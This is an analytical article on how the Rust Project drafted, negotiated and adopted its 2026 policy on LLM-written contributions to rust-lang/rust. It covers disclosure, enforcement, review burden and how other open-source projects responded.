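Nelson had also proposed a project-wide policy that left teams outside rust-lang/rust considerable freedom. When that proposal stalled, Nelson opened the narrower draft as pull request 1040 in the Forge's repository. It was stricter than the earlier proposal but applied only where moderators were struggling most.

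The first reviews of jyn514's draft were favorable. Jieyou Xu liked its concrete examples, which he preferred to "entire walls of text" that nobody would read, and David Wood was happy with it as an initial policy. Eight weeks later the pull request was still open. It had grown from 15 commits in early May to 69 by 12 June, as Nelson and others revised the text to meet objections.

### The alternatives that Nelson rejected

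In the PR's description, jyn514 gave reasons for rejecting six alternatives. The April version covered only three, and jyn514 added the other three later.

| Alternative | Advantage | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole project | Everyone would know the rules everywhere | Agreement seemed nearly impossible, and the compiler needs a higher standard of correctness than a tool like Clippy |
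| A total ban | None listed | The teams were unlikely to agree, and trying would make many people leave |
| A ban that included trivial changes | Easier to understand and moderate | People who meant to comply might have to discard a PR, rewrite it or tell "white lies" |
| Any "responsible and appropriate" use | None listed | Nobody could define it, so people would reargue every decision, and work that feels LLM-generated does harm even if it is good |
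| Separate standards for project members | Easier moderation and more room to experiment | It would reinforce existing power structures and seem unfriendly to newcomers |
| No policy | It would ban nothing useful, avoid legitimising LLMs and save time | Distrust would grow, moderators would decide case by case, and careful LLM users would have no guidance |

Nelson gave no evidence that attempting a ban would drive many people out. Clar Fon, on the other side, claimed that most of the project wanted a total ban and that a majority vote would have produced one, but nobody had held such a vote.

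Having no policy was a serious option. The compiler reviewer petrochenkov approved the draft but would also have been content to judge LLM contributions case by case, because rust-lang/rust wasn't getting many of them. In the August announcement, Nelson replied to this kind of argument that the project already had rules in unofficial moderation notes, so the choice was whether to publish them. That is a good answer, because newcomers had been breaking rules they had no way to find.

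The commenter Diggsey objected to where Nelson had drawn the line, asking whether maintainers would have to reject a short, clearly useful change because its author admitted that an LLM wrote it. Diggsey thought the LLM's degree of autonomy mattered more than whether it "created" anything, and described a scale from auto-completion, through writing tests, to building a whole product unaided. Diggsey wanted to promise a fair review to people who followed certain guidelines and let maintainers handle everything else as they liked. The adopted policy moved some way towards this by letting a reviewer agree to take such a change, but it still doesn't allow good LLM-written fixes submitted without prior agreement.

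### Temporary or lasting?

Niko Matsakis raised the broadest objection in April. He thought a few outspoken people, including him, were deciding the matter based on poor data. He would have accepted strict rules if they were explicitly temporary.

Nelson responded on 19 April with a count of the opinions people had sent privately since the draft appeared. Only three project members were unhappy, and all three, including Matsakis and TC, wanted looser rules. Nelson acknowledged that the sample wasn't representative but took it as a sign that no silent majority opposed the policy. Matsakis called this worse than having no data, because it suggested something that might be false. Jack Huey of the types team had not been counted and could think of at least three more people who wanted looser rules.

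On 20 April Matsakis proposed that the Leadership Council appoint three to five people to write a permanent policy. Nelson's rules would apply as long as that group made progress, and would lapse if it broke up without a result. Nelson asked whether he thought the draft was worse than no policy at all. Matsakis said it was, because it would set a precedent that put off future contributors and would leave people who favoured restrictions with no reason to compromise later.

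The disagreement was about what should happen if later talks failed. If the rules lapsed, anyone who preferred no rules would gain by letting the talks fail. Matsakis feared that if the rules stayed in force, anyone who liked them would gain by refusing to change them. Another commenter, alice-i-cecile, suggested that any fallback should ideally be a policy everyone disliked, so that both sides had a reason to replace it.

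Nelson refused to call the policy "interim" and set no expiry date. But the committee Oli Scherer proposed in June was close to the group Matsakis had asked for.

### How LLM-written code came back in

The April draft banned all LLM-written code except trivial changes. Huey found this so restrictive that he considered raising a formal concern. He suggested allowing such code if a particular reviewer had agreed in advance to take it, both author and reviewer had checked it thoroughly, and it was not critical. Another commenter added that the code should be well tested, which is less work when an LLM writes the tests. Wood also wanted to allow experiments that didn't involve uninterested maintainers.

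Nelson was sympathetic but doubted that the teams could agree on the experiment, so drafted it in a separate branch, where people could argue about it without holding up the rest. By 13 May it was in the main draft.

Huey was still not satisfied. Commenting on jyn514's May version, he wrote that a reviewer should be able to reject an LLM-written PR instantly if nobody had agreed to it beforehand, and that whoever agreed to a PR must also review it. He objected to having to notify a whole team before merging such code: "We trust our reviewers, and this is not trust." The adopted text includes his first two points. It replaces the team notification with the private channel for LLM-created PRs, with a statement that the channel is not meant as an extra gatekeeper.

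Matsakis made a similar complaint about the conditions themselves, calling the list "overkill and kind of insulting" because it implied that team members couldn't be trusted to review code. The adopted text's exception for members seems to be a response to this complaint, since its stated reason is trust in authors and reviewers to judge for themselves.

This is a separate standard for members, and on 12 June Nelson's PR description still included an argument against having one. In May, Josh Triplett of the libs team had wanted the draft to say that all contributors were subject to "the same uniform policy". The adopted text, like the draft, warns newcomers to expect closer scrutiny, but it leaves out Triplett's sentence, which the exception would have made false.

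The exception removes only one condition, but that condition protects soundness, so members get extra freedom in the code where a mistake can do the most damage. Nelson's original argument against separate standards fully applies to this exception. The policy strongly advises against using it, which reduces the risk but leaves the separate standards in place.

The circuit breaker was probably added after the rest of the experiment. TC reviewed the draft almost line by line in mid-May and didn't mention a limit on merges. The April draft allowed so little LLM-written code that it hardly needed one. Once the teams had agreed to admit more, a limit could reassure people who feared that the experiment would take over the repository.

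### Who had the right to decide?

By 13 May Scherer had started the final comment period (FCP). Some of the concerns that followed were easy to settle. The contributor Manishearth worried that the ban on LLM-written comments would stop people from attaching AI-generated security reports, then withdrew the concern because the draft already allowed clearly marked quotations.

Matsakis's concern was about procedure, so rewording the policy could not settle it. He argued that the Leadership Council should decide because rules for Rust's main repository would in effect commit the whole project. Reporters might call the Rust Foundation about the rules, and people would ask him to explain them. He had recently withdrawn a plan for the language team to work with Symposium, an AI-related initiative, because others had told him it would commit the project in the same way.

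Kobzol, who had made that argument about Symposium, thought this case was different because Symposium promoted AI programming, while this policy took neither side and came from the teams that did most of their work in the repository. Kobzol also argued that sending the policy to the council would defeat the purpose of narrowing it, called the concern a "filibuster", and asked why Matsakis hadn't raised it a month earlier, when Kobzol had asked him about exactly this.

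Matsakis conceded the same day that the teams had the right to set the policy, though he still doubted that it was wise. He denied trying to stall, pointing out that the council might well have been faster than a list of 40 checkboxes.

Manishearth partly agreed with each of them. Under their charter, top-level teams have the final say within their own areas, so Manishearth thought the council had no right to override them, but also thought "40-checkbox decisions" were unworkable. Manishearth wanted a small, trusted group to gather opinions and then decide, and thought lack of trust had been a persistent problem in Rust's governance.

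The language team was not part of the vote. On 14 May TC pointed out that the team mostly reviews proposals in rust-lang/rust issues and PR descriptions, where the draft would have banned LLM-written text. The draft would therefore have regulated the team's work without its approval. TC didn't want to restart the FCP and asked whether Nelson could narrow the scope instead. Nelson agreed to exempt language proposals and the reports that recommend making features permanent. The policy then no longer covered the language team's work, so the team stayed out of the vote and Nelson didn't have to collect its approvals.

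### Counting the approvals

Many members found the joint FCP confusing, so on 24 May Clar Fon posted a tally of approvals for each team. It treated a team as having passed once all but two of its listed members had approved. At first, compiler and libs were each one approval short. By 12 June, the updated tally showed that only libs was still one short.

| Team | People listed | Approvals needed | Approvals by 12 June |
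|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rustdoc | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Compiler | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Libs | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The same rule requires approval from a much larger share of a large team than of a small one. Compiler needed about 85% of its members and libs only 60%. But libs had just five members, so three who were away or undecided could hold up a text that all nine rustdoc members had approved. Santiago Pastorino was listed in both types and compiler and had ticked neither box, so each team could approve the text with at most one more box unticked.

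The tally does not include the bootstrap team, although Nelson had labelled the PR for that team on the first day, along with compiler, libs and rustdoc. The adopted text lists bootstrap among the five teams that ratified it, so the team's approval presumably came separately.

These approvals are better evidence of support than Nelson's count of private messages. They show that most of the people who would have to apply the policy found it acceptable, but not that they liked it. One approver, petrochenkov, described his approval as "rubber stamping".

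### The locks and Triplett's concerns

Nelson had intended the discussion mainly for project members, but many outsiders joined in mid-May. On 16 May Clar Fon wrote that people on various sites had been sharing quotations out of context, and that this had led to something "truly horrendous", without saying what it was. Many of the new commenters wanted to discuss the ethics of AI, which the thread's rules did not allow.

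Moderators locked the thread again on 17 May. They reopened it on 23 May but locked it the same day as "too heated". Nelson unlocked it on 24 May, after the RustWeek conference had ended.

The locks prevented reviewers as well as outsiders from commenting. Triplett had filed one blocking concern before the thread was locked and could not file a second. The first concern was that the draft policy let people use LLMs without disclosing it in PRs opened only for experiments. Triplett pointed out that contributors sometimes revive abandoned draft PRs or build on them, so they might unknowingly submit LLM-written code.

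TC replied that experiments nobody asked the teams to review were outside those teams' authority, and that people often open drafts with no description. Nelson thought it reasonable to expect anyone reusing a draft to ask its author whether an LLM had written it, much as they would check the licence of code from another project, and to assume one had if the author didn't answer. Huey strongly opposed a disclosure requirement for work that nobody was meant to review.

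After the thread reopened, Triplett discussed both concerns with Nelson, Huey and Amanieu, another member of the libs team, and promised not to "just let the block sit there". On 10 June Nelson reported that they had found a way forward but that writing it up would have to wait.

The adopted text compromises on the first concern by recommending disclosure, for Triplett's reason, but not requiring it while a PR is marked as an experiment. Someone can still pick up an undisclosed draft, but the marking should prompt them to ask.

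### Would the policy be too hard to change?

In May the draft allowed major changes to the policy if a simple majority of the teams' members approved and nobody had an outstanding concern. TC noticed that the second condition cancelled out the first, because one objector could block a change that everyone else supported. Triplett preferred a full final comment period (FCP), since Rust doesn't usually decide by majority. Nelson wanted the policy to be fairly easy to amend and settled on the lighter major change proposal (MCP), which required two approvals and no concerns from each team.

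Tyler Mandry, a compiler team member who was not among the 13 people in the tally, objected on 11 June. Mandry thought that MCPs worked well enough for technical questions, but that somebody in such a large team would always have a concern about AI, so requiring that nobody have one would cement "a bias for inaction". Mandry wanted each team to make policy through its own lightweight process, with a fallback for teams that had none. Mandry also wanted the text to state that a team could withdraw without the others' permission.

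The approval counts support Mandry. Passing the original policy took 24 approvals across the four teams in the tally, while amending it takes only two from each of the five teams. But if each of the 30 people in the tally independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a given amendment, the chance that nobody objects is about 21% (0.95^30). A concern need not block an amendment, because its author may withdraw it after a change of wording. On a question of values, though, there may be no wording that satisfies everyone.

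This bias hurts people who want looser rules more than those who want strict ones, because the existing rules are restrictive and blocking an amendment preserves them. TC predicted in May that relaxing the policy would be extremely difficult for this reason.

Clar Fon replied that the teams could not set separate policies in a shared repository. A change to the standard library can greatly affect the compiler, and some PRs alter both, so the two teams' review standards have to stay similar. Rustdoc could perhaps move its code elsewhere, but compiler and libs could not. Clar Fon also said that libs planned to let an FCP override concerns about its proposals for new library features. Uncontroversial proposals would still be decided quickly, and disputed ones would go to a fuller vote.

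Clar Fon was right about the shared code, but that is a reason to coordinate and doesn't justify giving every individual a veto. The libs plan would have addressed Mandry's main objection better than the draft's rule did.

The adopted policy keeps the rule. The only way around it is the Leadership Council's power to change the amendment procedure if it becomes unworkable, and the text specifically mentions the case of a team that can no longer make decisions about its own area. Mandry got a fallback, but it applies only after the ordinary procedure has failed, and the policy gives teams no explicit right to withdraw.

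TC had more success with a related request. The May draft let the council dissolve the policy only on evidence that it was harming Rust's reputation. TC wanted the council to be able to replace the policy with a project-wide one without such evidence. Clar Fon saw a conflict of interest because TC sat on the council. Under the adopted text, rules from a dedicated project-wide body take precedence automatically.

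### What changed between April and August

| Subject | April drafts | Mid-May draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial LLM-written code | Banned | Allowed if a reviewer agrees and the code meets the conditions | Also allowed, with an exception for members and a circuit breaker |
| Trivial changes | Authors had to retype the LLM's suggestion | No retyping | No retyping, and a new definition of "trivial" |
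| Studying an LLM's solution, then writing a new one | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed freely | Allowed freely |
| Posting LLM-written comments | A Code of Conduct violation at one stage | Banned, with the response left to reviewers and moderators | The same |
| Major amendments | No set procedure at first | A simple majority and no concerns | Two approvals and no concerns in each team |

TC was responsible for the change to the third row. TC argued that if a contributor wrote the final code from scratch, the LLM's version was only study material, and the project didn't ask people which books they had read. Clar Fon compared using the LLM's version this way to reading a friend's homework before writing your own, and noted that programmers who reimplement a product sometimes refuse to look at leaked source code for this reason. Both comparisons are fair, but TC's version is more consistent,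 because the draft already let people ask an LLM about the code without disclosure, and a wrong answer there could mislead them just as badly.

The definition of "trivial" changed because the draft had borrowed the "threshold of originality" from copyright law. The commenter xtqqczze pointed out that if LLM output can never qualify for copyright, all of it falls below the threshold, so every LLM-written change would count as trivial. Clar Fon, who had defended the term, found this argument compelling, and the adopted definition doesn't depend on copyright.

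Darksonn, a project member, argued that a newcomer who pastes an LLM's reply should be told why it is unwelcome rather than given a formal warning. Nelson then removed the penalty for LLM-written comments, rewriting the section so that it treated only dishonesty as a violation of the Code of Conduct.

Some of the adopted text came from people who had opposed the draft. Wood had warned that readers would misunderstand the policy unless it explained its basis, and quoted an earlier passage by Matsakis about the lack of "a full consensus" on AI and the goals that contributors still shared. Nelson added a modified version of the passage, replacing "not yet" with a prediction that there would probably never be a consensus. The general permission for any use whose output only the contributor sees also follows a suggestion by Matsakis almost word for word. Neither Matsakis nor TC had a vote, but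 both considerably influenced the text that the others approved.

The negotiation made the policy longer and harder to follow. Xu had praised the first version for its brevity, but by mid-May Matsakis found the draft "bewildering". He would have reduced it to three points: private use is fine, public use is mostly banned, and people can opt in to an experiment. TC proposed a freeze of perhaps a year on changes to the policy, which Nelson was willing to accept as long as the guidance stayed easy to edit. Nelson later moved technical advice into separate guides. The adopted policy has these guides but no freeze.

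### The merge and Nelson's defence

The teams merged the PR between 12 June, when it was still open, and 5 August, when Nelson announced the policy. The opening post of *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* points to PR 1040 as the place where it happened.

In the announcement, Nelson wrote, "I do not think every rule in this policy is wholly good." Nelson still defended the policy, arguing that written rules are better than unwritten ones and that a policy "everyone kinda dislikes" would push Rust to improve how it governs itself.

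Relying on that dislike was risky, because people can tolerate an unpopular rule for years if changing it takes enough effort. But by late November, the council had selected a team to work on LLM policy, which could make another vote on this scale unnecessary.

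## Can the rules be enforced, and what has the trial shown?

A contributor can have an LLM write a bug fix, edit out anything that looks generated, and submit it without mentioning the LLM. If the contributor understands the code, a reviewer has almost no way to tell that an LLM wrote it. Ben Kimock wrote in the Rust Project's February document that a developer who uses AI carefully enough is "indistinguishable from a developer who catches on to new topics very quickly". The August policy states that many of its clauses are unenforceable, and Nelson wrote in the announcement that this "is not a bug".

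### Why have a rule that nobody can enforce?

Before August, an author whose PR turned out to be written by an LLM could say they hadn't known they had to disclose it, and moderators had to guess whether the author was confused or deceiving them. Now an author who uses an LLM has to either disclose it or knowingly break a published rule. Nelson called this a "bright-line rule". Moderators can identify a violation from what someone did, and need to consider intent only when deciding how to respond. They may just explain the rule to someone who forgot to disclose, but an author who lied faces the penalties for dishonesty.

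The Rust Project refers readers to an essay on money-laundering rules for the background to this idea. Banks ask customers who they are and where large deposits come from. If a drug dealer lies to the bank, the lie can be an offence in itself, and prosecutors may find it much easier to prove than the drug dealing. Similarly, Rust's moderators only have to show that an LLM wrote the code and that the author hid this, not that the author failed to understand it.

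The policy is easier to enforce than TC's April proposal, which TC closed because moderators couldn't have enforced it fairly. That proposal depended on whether an author had checked the work carefully, which nobody else can observe. Whether an LLM wrote the code is at least a question of fact, but moderators still need evidence, and an author who stays silent may leave none. The rule therefore works best on honest people who need to know what to do and on dishonest people who are careless enough to leave evidence.

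The policy also quotes the saying that "the optimal amount of fraud is not zero". A shop could end card fraud by refusing all cards, but it would probably lose more in sales than it saved. Rust could similarly catch more hidden LLM use by questioning every author, but this would take up the reviewers' time that the policy is supposed to protect, and most of those authors would have done nothing wrong.

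The bright line is less useful for trivial changes, where authors must disclose even auto-completed text. In the public thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, Nelson called this requirement "probably overboard", was open to relaxing it, and thought dictation needed no disclosure. Relaxing the rule would probably strengthen it, because a missing disclosure is weak evidence of dishonesty if many honest programmers break the rule whenever they press Tab to complete a line.

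### Do strict rules make people hide their AI use?

Turbo87 had predicted that people would respond to a ban by hiding their use of AI. Turbo87 preferred a graded scale, from no assistance to substantive assistance, similar to the one at Renovate, a tool that updates software dependencies. Marco Ieni supported asking authors how they had used AI, and also wanted to ask whether they hoped to join a team or were making a single contribution.

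A scale makes honesty less costly for people who used AI only a little, because they don't have to put themselves in the same category as someone who generated a whole PR. The details matter, however. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of contribution guidelines, describes a three-level scale used by the project picoclaw:

- AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it;
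- AI wrote a draft, and the contributor changed it significantly;
- the contributor led the work, and AI gave suggestions or wasn't involved.

The last level groups people who avoid AI with people who use it for advice, so the scale can't show how many contributors work without AI.

No scale will help much if reviewers treat honest authors worse. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) found that many projects try to reassure contributors that they want disclosure to decide how closely to review a change, not to police anyone's tools. Spec Kit, for example, tells contributors that without disclosure it is harder to know "how much scrutiny to apply".

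Rust can't offer quite the same reassurance, because its policy deliberately treats LLM-written code differently from other code. Authors who disclose such code have to meet the experiment's conditions, but they can avoid those conditions and go straight to the normal queue by lying. The penalty for lying deters this only if the author thinks there is a fair chance of getting caught.

In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, one contributor described how being honest about using LLMs could count against them. They had more than 100 PRs in the Rust repository, going back over a decade, and believed that LLMs had improved the quality of their work. Somebody moved their review request to the #llm-mentoring channel, which they found patronising: "I don't need mentoring, thank you very much." They felt that the community now put their work in a "slop" queue without judging its merits. Another participant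 sympathised, but noted that the contributor had managed without LLMs for years and asked them to do so again while the experiments continued.

The contributor never threatened to hide anything, but the experience gives others in the same position a reason to say nothing, which is what Turbo87 feared. Renaming the channel, or adding a separate one for experienced contributors, would remove some of the insult without loosening any rule.

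### How often do people disclose?

Many projects now require disclosure. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 137 of the policies it examined (48.8%) required disclosure, while 4.6% stated that it was not required. Under Python's policy, disclosure is appreciated but optional. Debian, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, also encourages disclosure without requiring it, according to Pogorelec's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026).

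People seem to disclose far less often than these policies suggest. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports a search for disclosures in the commit messages and PRs of 19 scientific software projects.

| Projects | Number that ask for disclosure | Share of 2026 PRs with a disclosure, in the median project |
|---|---|---|
| 11 quantum computing projects | 3 | 0.43% |
| 8 other scientific Python projects | 8 | 4.56% |

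The share was about ten times as high in the group where every project asked. This suggests that asking helps, but the two groups may also differ in how much their contributors use AI. A single contributor can also distort the figures. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 had a disclosure, but one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

These rates are minimums, because nobody knows how many of the other PRs involved AI. Raskin and colleagues measured the 14% disclosure rate only among PRs that maintainers had marked as slop, so it is weak evidence about careful users.

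The evidence is compatible with Turbo87's prediction but doesn't test it. A good test would compare disclosure in the same project before and after it adopted stricter rules, with an independent estimate of actual AI use. The existing figures suggest that a lenient policy isn't enough to make people disclose. Turbo87's scale would probably get more honest answers than a ban, but many people might still leave it blank or choose the lowest level.

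### The danger of false accusations

Reviewers might try to make up for missing disclosures by looking for prose or code that seems LLM-written. Suppose 1,000 PRs arrive with no disclosure, and an LLM wrote 100 of them. A skilled reviewer recognises 80 of the 100 and suspects only 10% of the other 900. That reviewer would accuse 170 people, 90 of them wrongly.

Those 90 would include a disproportionate number of the second-language writers, neurodivergent people and over-explainers whom the policy warns about. LLM prose tends to be formal, thorough and polite, and so is the writing of many people who learned English at school or who worry about being misunderstood. The contributor yaahc had hoped that AI could make neurodivergent communication more neurotypical, because misunderstandings were so frequent, but it worked no better than an ordinary grammar tool. Such contributors can have trouble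 with reviewers whether or not they use an LLM.

The Rust Project's guide for reviewers is not fully consistent with the policy's principle that "style is not evidence". Its list of "obvious" signs of LLM use includes PR descriptions that state the exact tests the author ran, but a careful newcomer might well include the full test command to show they had done the work. After Nelson mentioned people who cited `git diff --check` as proof of testing, one reader joked that the project would have to "find another signal". Publishing a list of signs makes it less useful, since anyone can tell their LLM to avoid everything on it.

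The guide's suggested message for closing these PRs is also awkward because it publicly tells the author that the PR "appears to be LLM-generated", although the policy strongly prefers private reports to public accusations. The message is meant only for obvious cases and invites the author to submit other PRs, but a wrongly accused newcomer might not come back.

Reviewers often don't need to determine whether an LLM wrote the code. For borderline PRs, the guide suggests asking the author to reproduce the bug, explain the change in their own words, identify edge cases, or add and justify tests. Someone who wrote the code can do this, as can someone who has properly studied code written by an LLM. If the author can't, the reviewer has a good reason to close the PR without accusing them of anything. Reviewers may also close a PR if its author deleted the template's question about LLM use without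 answering it. This bright-line rule is easy to enforce because anyone can see that the answer is missing.

If a reviewer still doubts an author's denial, the moderators can compare the case with others they have seen. They also want to hear about innocent people, which is sensible because those cases could show how often reviewers' suspicions are wrong. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, has a harsher policy. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, it does not penalise AI use but rejects PRs on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. That gives AI users a stronger reason to be honest, but it hurts people whose writing merely arouses suspicion.

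### Should the code's history record which AI wrote it?

In June 2026 a dispute began over where to keep the disclosures. The draft policy required an `ai-assisted` label on LLM-created PRs. The contributor Walter Pearce pointed out that this label exists only on GitHub. It isn't part of the history that Git, the version-control program, stores with the code, so a copy of the repository wouldn't include it. Other projects put a line such as "Co-Authored-By" in the commit message, and that line usually names the model too.

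Nelson suggested having a bot copy the label into the PR's description, because the merge bot, bors, includes the description in its merge message. But Nelson worried that people outside the project might search the history years later to find contributors to harass. Moderators can lock a PR's discussion, but Nelson didn't think GitHub gave them similar control over comments on commits. Removing a line from a commit message would also require rewriting the history of the main branch.

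Pearce wanted the records because the project was calling this an experiment, yet without them it would have no consistent data on which models people had used or where each one did well. Pearce also wanted them for security. If a government banned a model, or someone discovered that a model had been maliciously manipulated, Rust might need to remove everything that model had written.

In the discussion under the draft, jyn514 replied that removal was unrealistic because later changes build on earlier ones, so fully removing one model's work would usually mean rewriting the code completely. Nelson compared it to relicensing a project when one contributor refuses to agree and somebody has to remove all of that person's code.

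Nelson was probably right about removal, but the records would also help reviewers find code to re-examine. If a model turned out to insert subtle security flaws, reviewers would want to check every change it had written, even if they kept most of them. With a list of 40 PRs, they could start the same day instead of having to contact everyone who had submitted a labelled PR and rely on their memories of which model they had used.

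Automatic co-author lines wouldn't provide a reliable list either. Another commenter said that most of the lines came from Claude Code and Copilot, while tools such as Codex added none by default. Copilot, Cursor and OpenCode listed their own names even when running another company's model. TheElectronWill also thought the lines looked like advertising.

The participants moved towards a compromise that would record LLM use in the merge message instead of tagging individual commits. Pearce was willing to accept the information in either Git's history or GitHub's records, as long as a program could read it. One project member thought it was useful to name the model but most important to record whether an LLM had been involved at all.

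The teams adopted less than this. The policy requires the `ai-assisted` label and a notice in a private Zulip channel, but has no rule about commit messages or model names. One of the later PR templates includes instructions for keeping a disclosure out of the permanent history. Nelson's concern about harassment therefore influenced the result more than Pearce's request for data did, though a program can still find the labelled PRs through GitHub.

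### What has the experiment shown so far?

By early December 2026, four months after the announcement, the Rust Project had published no results from the experiment, including any count of `ai-assisted` PRs or report on what had happened to them. The Rust Project (2026) listed the policy among its recent news in an update on 31 August but gave no figures. A participant in the public thread had promised a survey that would ask maintainers and recent contributors more detailed questions than whether they were for or against LLMs, but no results from it had appeared either.

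The committee that Oli Scherer proposed has made more progress. In its June update, the Rust Project said such a group should be able to keep up with the AI industry without changing the rules too often. The Project now lists an LLM policy team, which had not published any project-wide rules by early December.

The policy sets no targets for the experiment's questions about usefulness, learning and repeat contributions, so supporters and critics could look at the same results and each claim success. Anyone can count the labelled PRs on GitHub, but the count wouldn't settle much:

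- **Usefulness.** A merged PR was acceptable to its reviewer, but the label doesn't show how long the review took. The merge rate would also be misleading, because each author is supposed to find a willing reviewer before opening the PR.
- **Learning.** Somebody would have to follow authors over time and see whether they could explain and fix more on their own. Members of the private channel may find this hard to discuss, because the policy puts authors' effort and intentions off limits there.
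- **Repeat contributions.** A newcomer might begin with an LLM, learn the code and then write the next PR by hand. That would be a great success, but the newcomer would vanish from the labelled data.
- **The amount of AI involved.** A PR with one LLM-written function gets the same label as a PR that an LLM wrote entirely. Turbo87's scale would have separated them.

The label also misses PRs whose contributors hide their use of an LLM. This affects the circuit breaker, which is supposed to stop LLM-created PRs from exceeding half of all merges. If LLMs wrote 60% of the merged PRs but contributors disclosed only a third of those, the official share would be 20% and the circuit breaker would not trip.

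An anonymous survey could help measure this gap. Suppose 30% of recent contributors said they had submitted LLM-written code, but only 10% had a PR with the label. If the answers were representative, about two thirds of the people submitting such code would be hiding it. People with strong opinions about AI would probably reply more often than others, so the project would need to invite a random sample and get most of them to answer.

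## How did the wider community and other projects respond?

Online comments are the main evidence of how people received the policy, since there are no survey results. The comments contain good arguments and exposed some gaps in the rules, but they can't show how many Rust users support the policy because people with mild opinions seldom join these discussions.

The official thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, drew only about a dozen replies in its first few days. Several people thanked Nelson and the others who had worked on the text. One Rust user who had only watched the negotiations called the result "a solid transient optimum" until the project could agree on rules for all its repositories.

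### Dictation and tab completion

A programmer with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked the most practical questions, which were about dictation and AI tab completion. Nelson's answers were lenient, but the policy doesn't include them, so someone who reads only the policy will conclude that they must disclose every completion they accept.

The programmer described tab completion as a way to avoid typing something they already had in mind, but they had also seen it turn a comment describing the desired result into an obscure command they didn't know for the video tool ffmpeg. Another participant pointed out that "smarter tab complete" could mean anything from ranking an editor's usual suggestions to rewriting the whole project at the press of a key. A GitHub Copilot user reported that it corrected typos and finished phrases but also suggested edits across several functions, and that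 its larger blocks could be "almost right yet subtly wrong".

A general exemption for auto-completion would be too broad, since people could use it to submit whole generated functions without disclosure. Rust could instead exempt only trivial completions from disclosure, using its existing definition of "trivial".

One participant made a similar distinction for dictation software. In their view, software that uses context to decide whether a speaker meant "foo bar" or `foo_bar` is still transcribing. If it replaces the variable the speaker named with one it predicts they meant, it is interpreting their intent, and using it is closer to telling an LLM what code to write.

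### The complaint about merit

The contributor who found the #llm-mentoring channel patronising, a member of the Rust community since before version 1.0, also objected more broadly that the policy created "a presumption of inferiority" around LLM-assisted work. They thought reviewers should judge each contribution on its merits.

Judging every PR on its merits takes reviewers' time, which Rust is short of. A contributor's long record of good PRs is one of the few easily checked signs that a new one deserves that time, but the policy makes little use of it. The exception for critical code depends on membership of the rust-lang organisation, so a contributor who isn't a member doesn't qualify, even after a decade of good work.

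The Rust Project's guide advises reviewers to point people to the mentoring channel "liberally", so sending this contributor there may not have reflected anyone's opinion of their ability. The reply asking them to do without LLMs for now overstated the restriction, because they could already submit LLM-written code if they found a willing reviewer.

### What outsiders asked and argued

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, someone who admired the policy asked how a newcomer who knows no Rust reviewers could arrange a review in advance. They noted that Linux has a script that tells contributors whom to email. One person thought that a newcomer needed an RFC and then a major change proposal. Another pointed out that most changes need neither, and advised the newcomer to get involved in discussions first and write the code without an LLM. A third person later correctly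 suggested the #llm-mentoring channel.

The confusion is understandable, because the channel's name appears in the announcement and the guides but not in the policy. Adding it there would be an easy improvement that would tell newcomers where to ask, although they would still need a reviewer to volunteer.

Many of the other comments discussed whether the policy restricts the right thing. One critic argued that creating code is the easy part, so the rules let an LLM do a contributor's thinking as long as the contributor can type out the answer. This is a fair criticism of the rule that lets people study an LLM's fix and then write their own, because someone could follow it and learn very little. But rewriting the fix at least makes the contributor go through every part of it, and a reviewer can still ask them to explain it.

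Another critic called it a myth that anyone deeply understands complex code, even code they wrote a week earlier. A defender of the policy countered that Fabrice Bellard, who created the video project FFmpeg, surely understood it deeply. Someone else replied that Bellard had not worked on it since 2003. A third, more convincing position was that even an exceptional programmer forgets details but can quickly recover an understanding of code they once knew well. This is close to Naur's idea of a program's theory.

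One commenter compared AI to a jet engine and predicted that projects restricting it would fall behind. Others replied that a programming language doesn't need to change quickly, and that a mistake in one affects all the software people build with it. Their reply is strong for new features but weaker for bug fixes, which users want soon. But writing fixes faster won't get them to users sooner if they have to wait for a reviewer.

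Several LLM users welcomed the ban on harassment, and some described insults they had received elsewhere. One defender argued that this rule and the disclosure rule depend on each other, because people won't disclose LLM use if they expect abuse for it, and reviewers will remain suspicious of everyone if people don't disclose. Another commenter worried that reviewers would mistakenly close newcomers' PRs as "AI". When someone replied that closing a PR is not the same as banning its author, the commenter answered that the difference matters little to a newcomer's morale.

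DeVault reposted, without comment, the list of topics banned from discussion of the May draft. Crosley (2026) approved of the draft in *Rust's Draft LLM Policy Draws the Right Line*. In May, FPtje (2026), a member of the Haskell community, acknowledged the draft's nuance in *Anti-LLM Sentiment Considered Harmful* but thought it sounded "pretty much like a soft ban" because authors needed a reviewer's consent in advance.

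Trade sites emphasized different parts of the August policy. Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions* stressed that the policy applied only to certain teams in one repository. It's FOSS said in its headline that AI could no longer "rampage" through Rust's code, then explained that a narrow, disclosed experiment would still allow some AI-generated code. The policy's slogan, "But not to create", probably led people to overlook the experiment.

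### Is a contribution worth the time it takes to review?

Other projects were facing the same problem. The contributor Jane Lusby surveyed LLM policies ranging from QEMU's ban to the Linux kernel's acceptance of AI-assisted work, and Rust's teams could compare their draft with her survey.

The Linux kernel community took up the question fairly calmly. Corbet (2025) reported in August that it had not yet received a flood of AI-written patches. Discussion had picked up after a June talk in which the developer Sasha Levin described using an LLM to generate a kernel patch. Under the kernel's current rules, a person must sign off on each patch to certify the right to submit it, and contributors credit an LLM's help with an "Assisted-by" line.

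The LLVM project, whose compiler toolkit Rust uses, needed rules because of a rise in "LLM-assisted nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may use any tools, but they must read and review all of the output before they ask anyone else to. They must also answer questions about it and label contributions that contain a substantial amount of generated material.

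Under the "golden rule" in LLVM's policy, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. LLVM takes the idea from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, in which a contribution is "extractive" if the work of reviewing and merging it outweighs the benefit to the project's producers. Rust's policy also uses the word "extractive".

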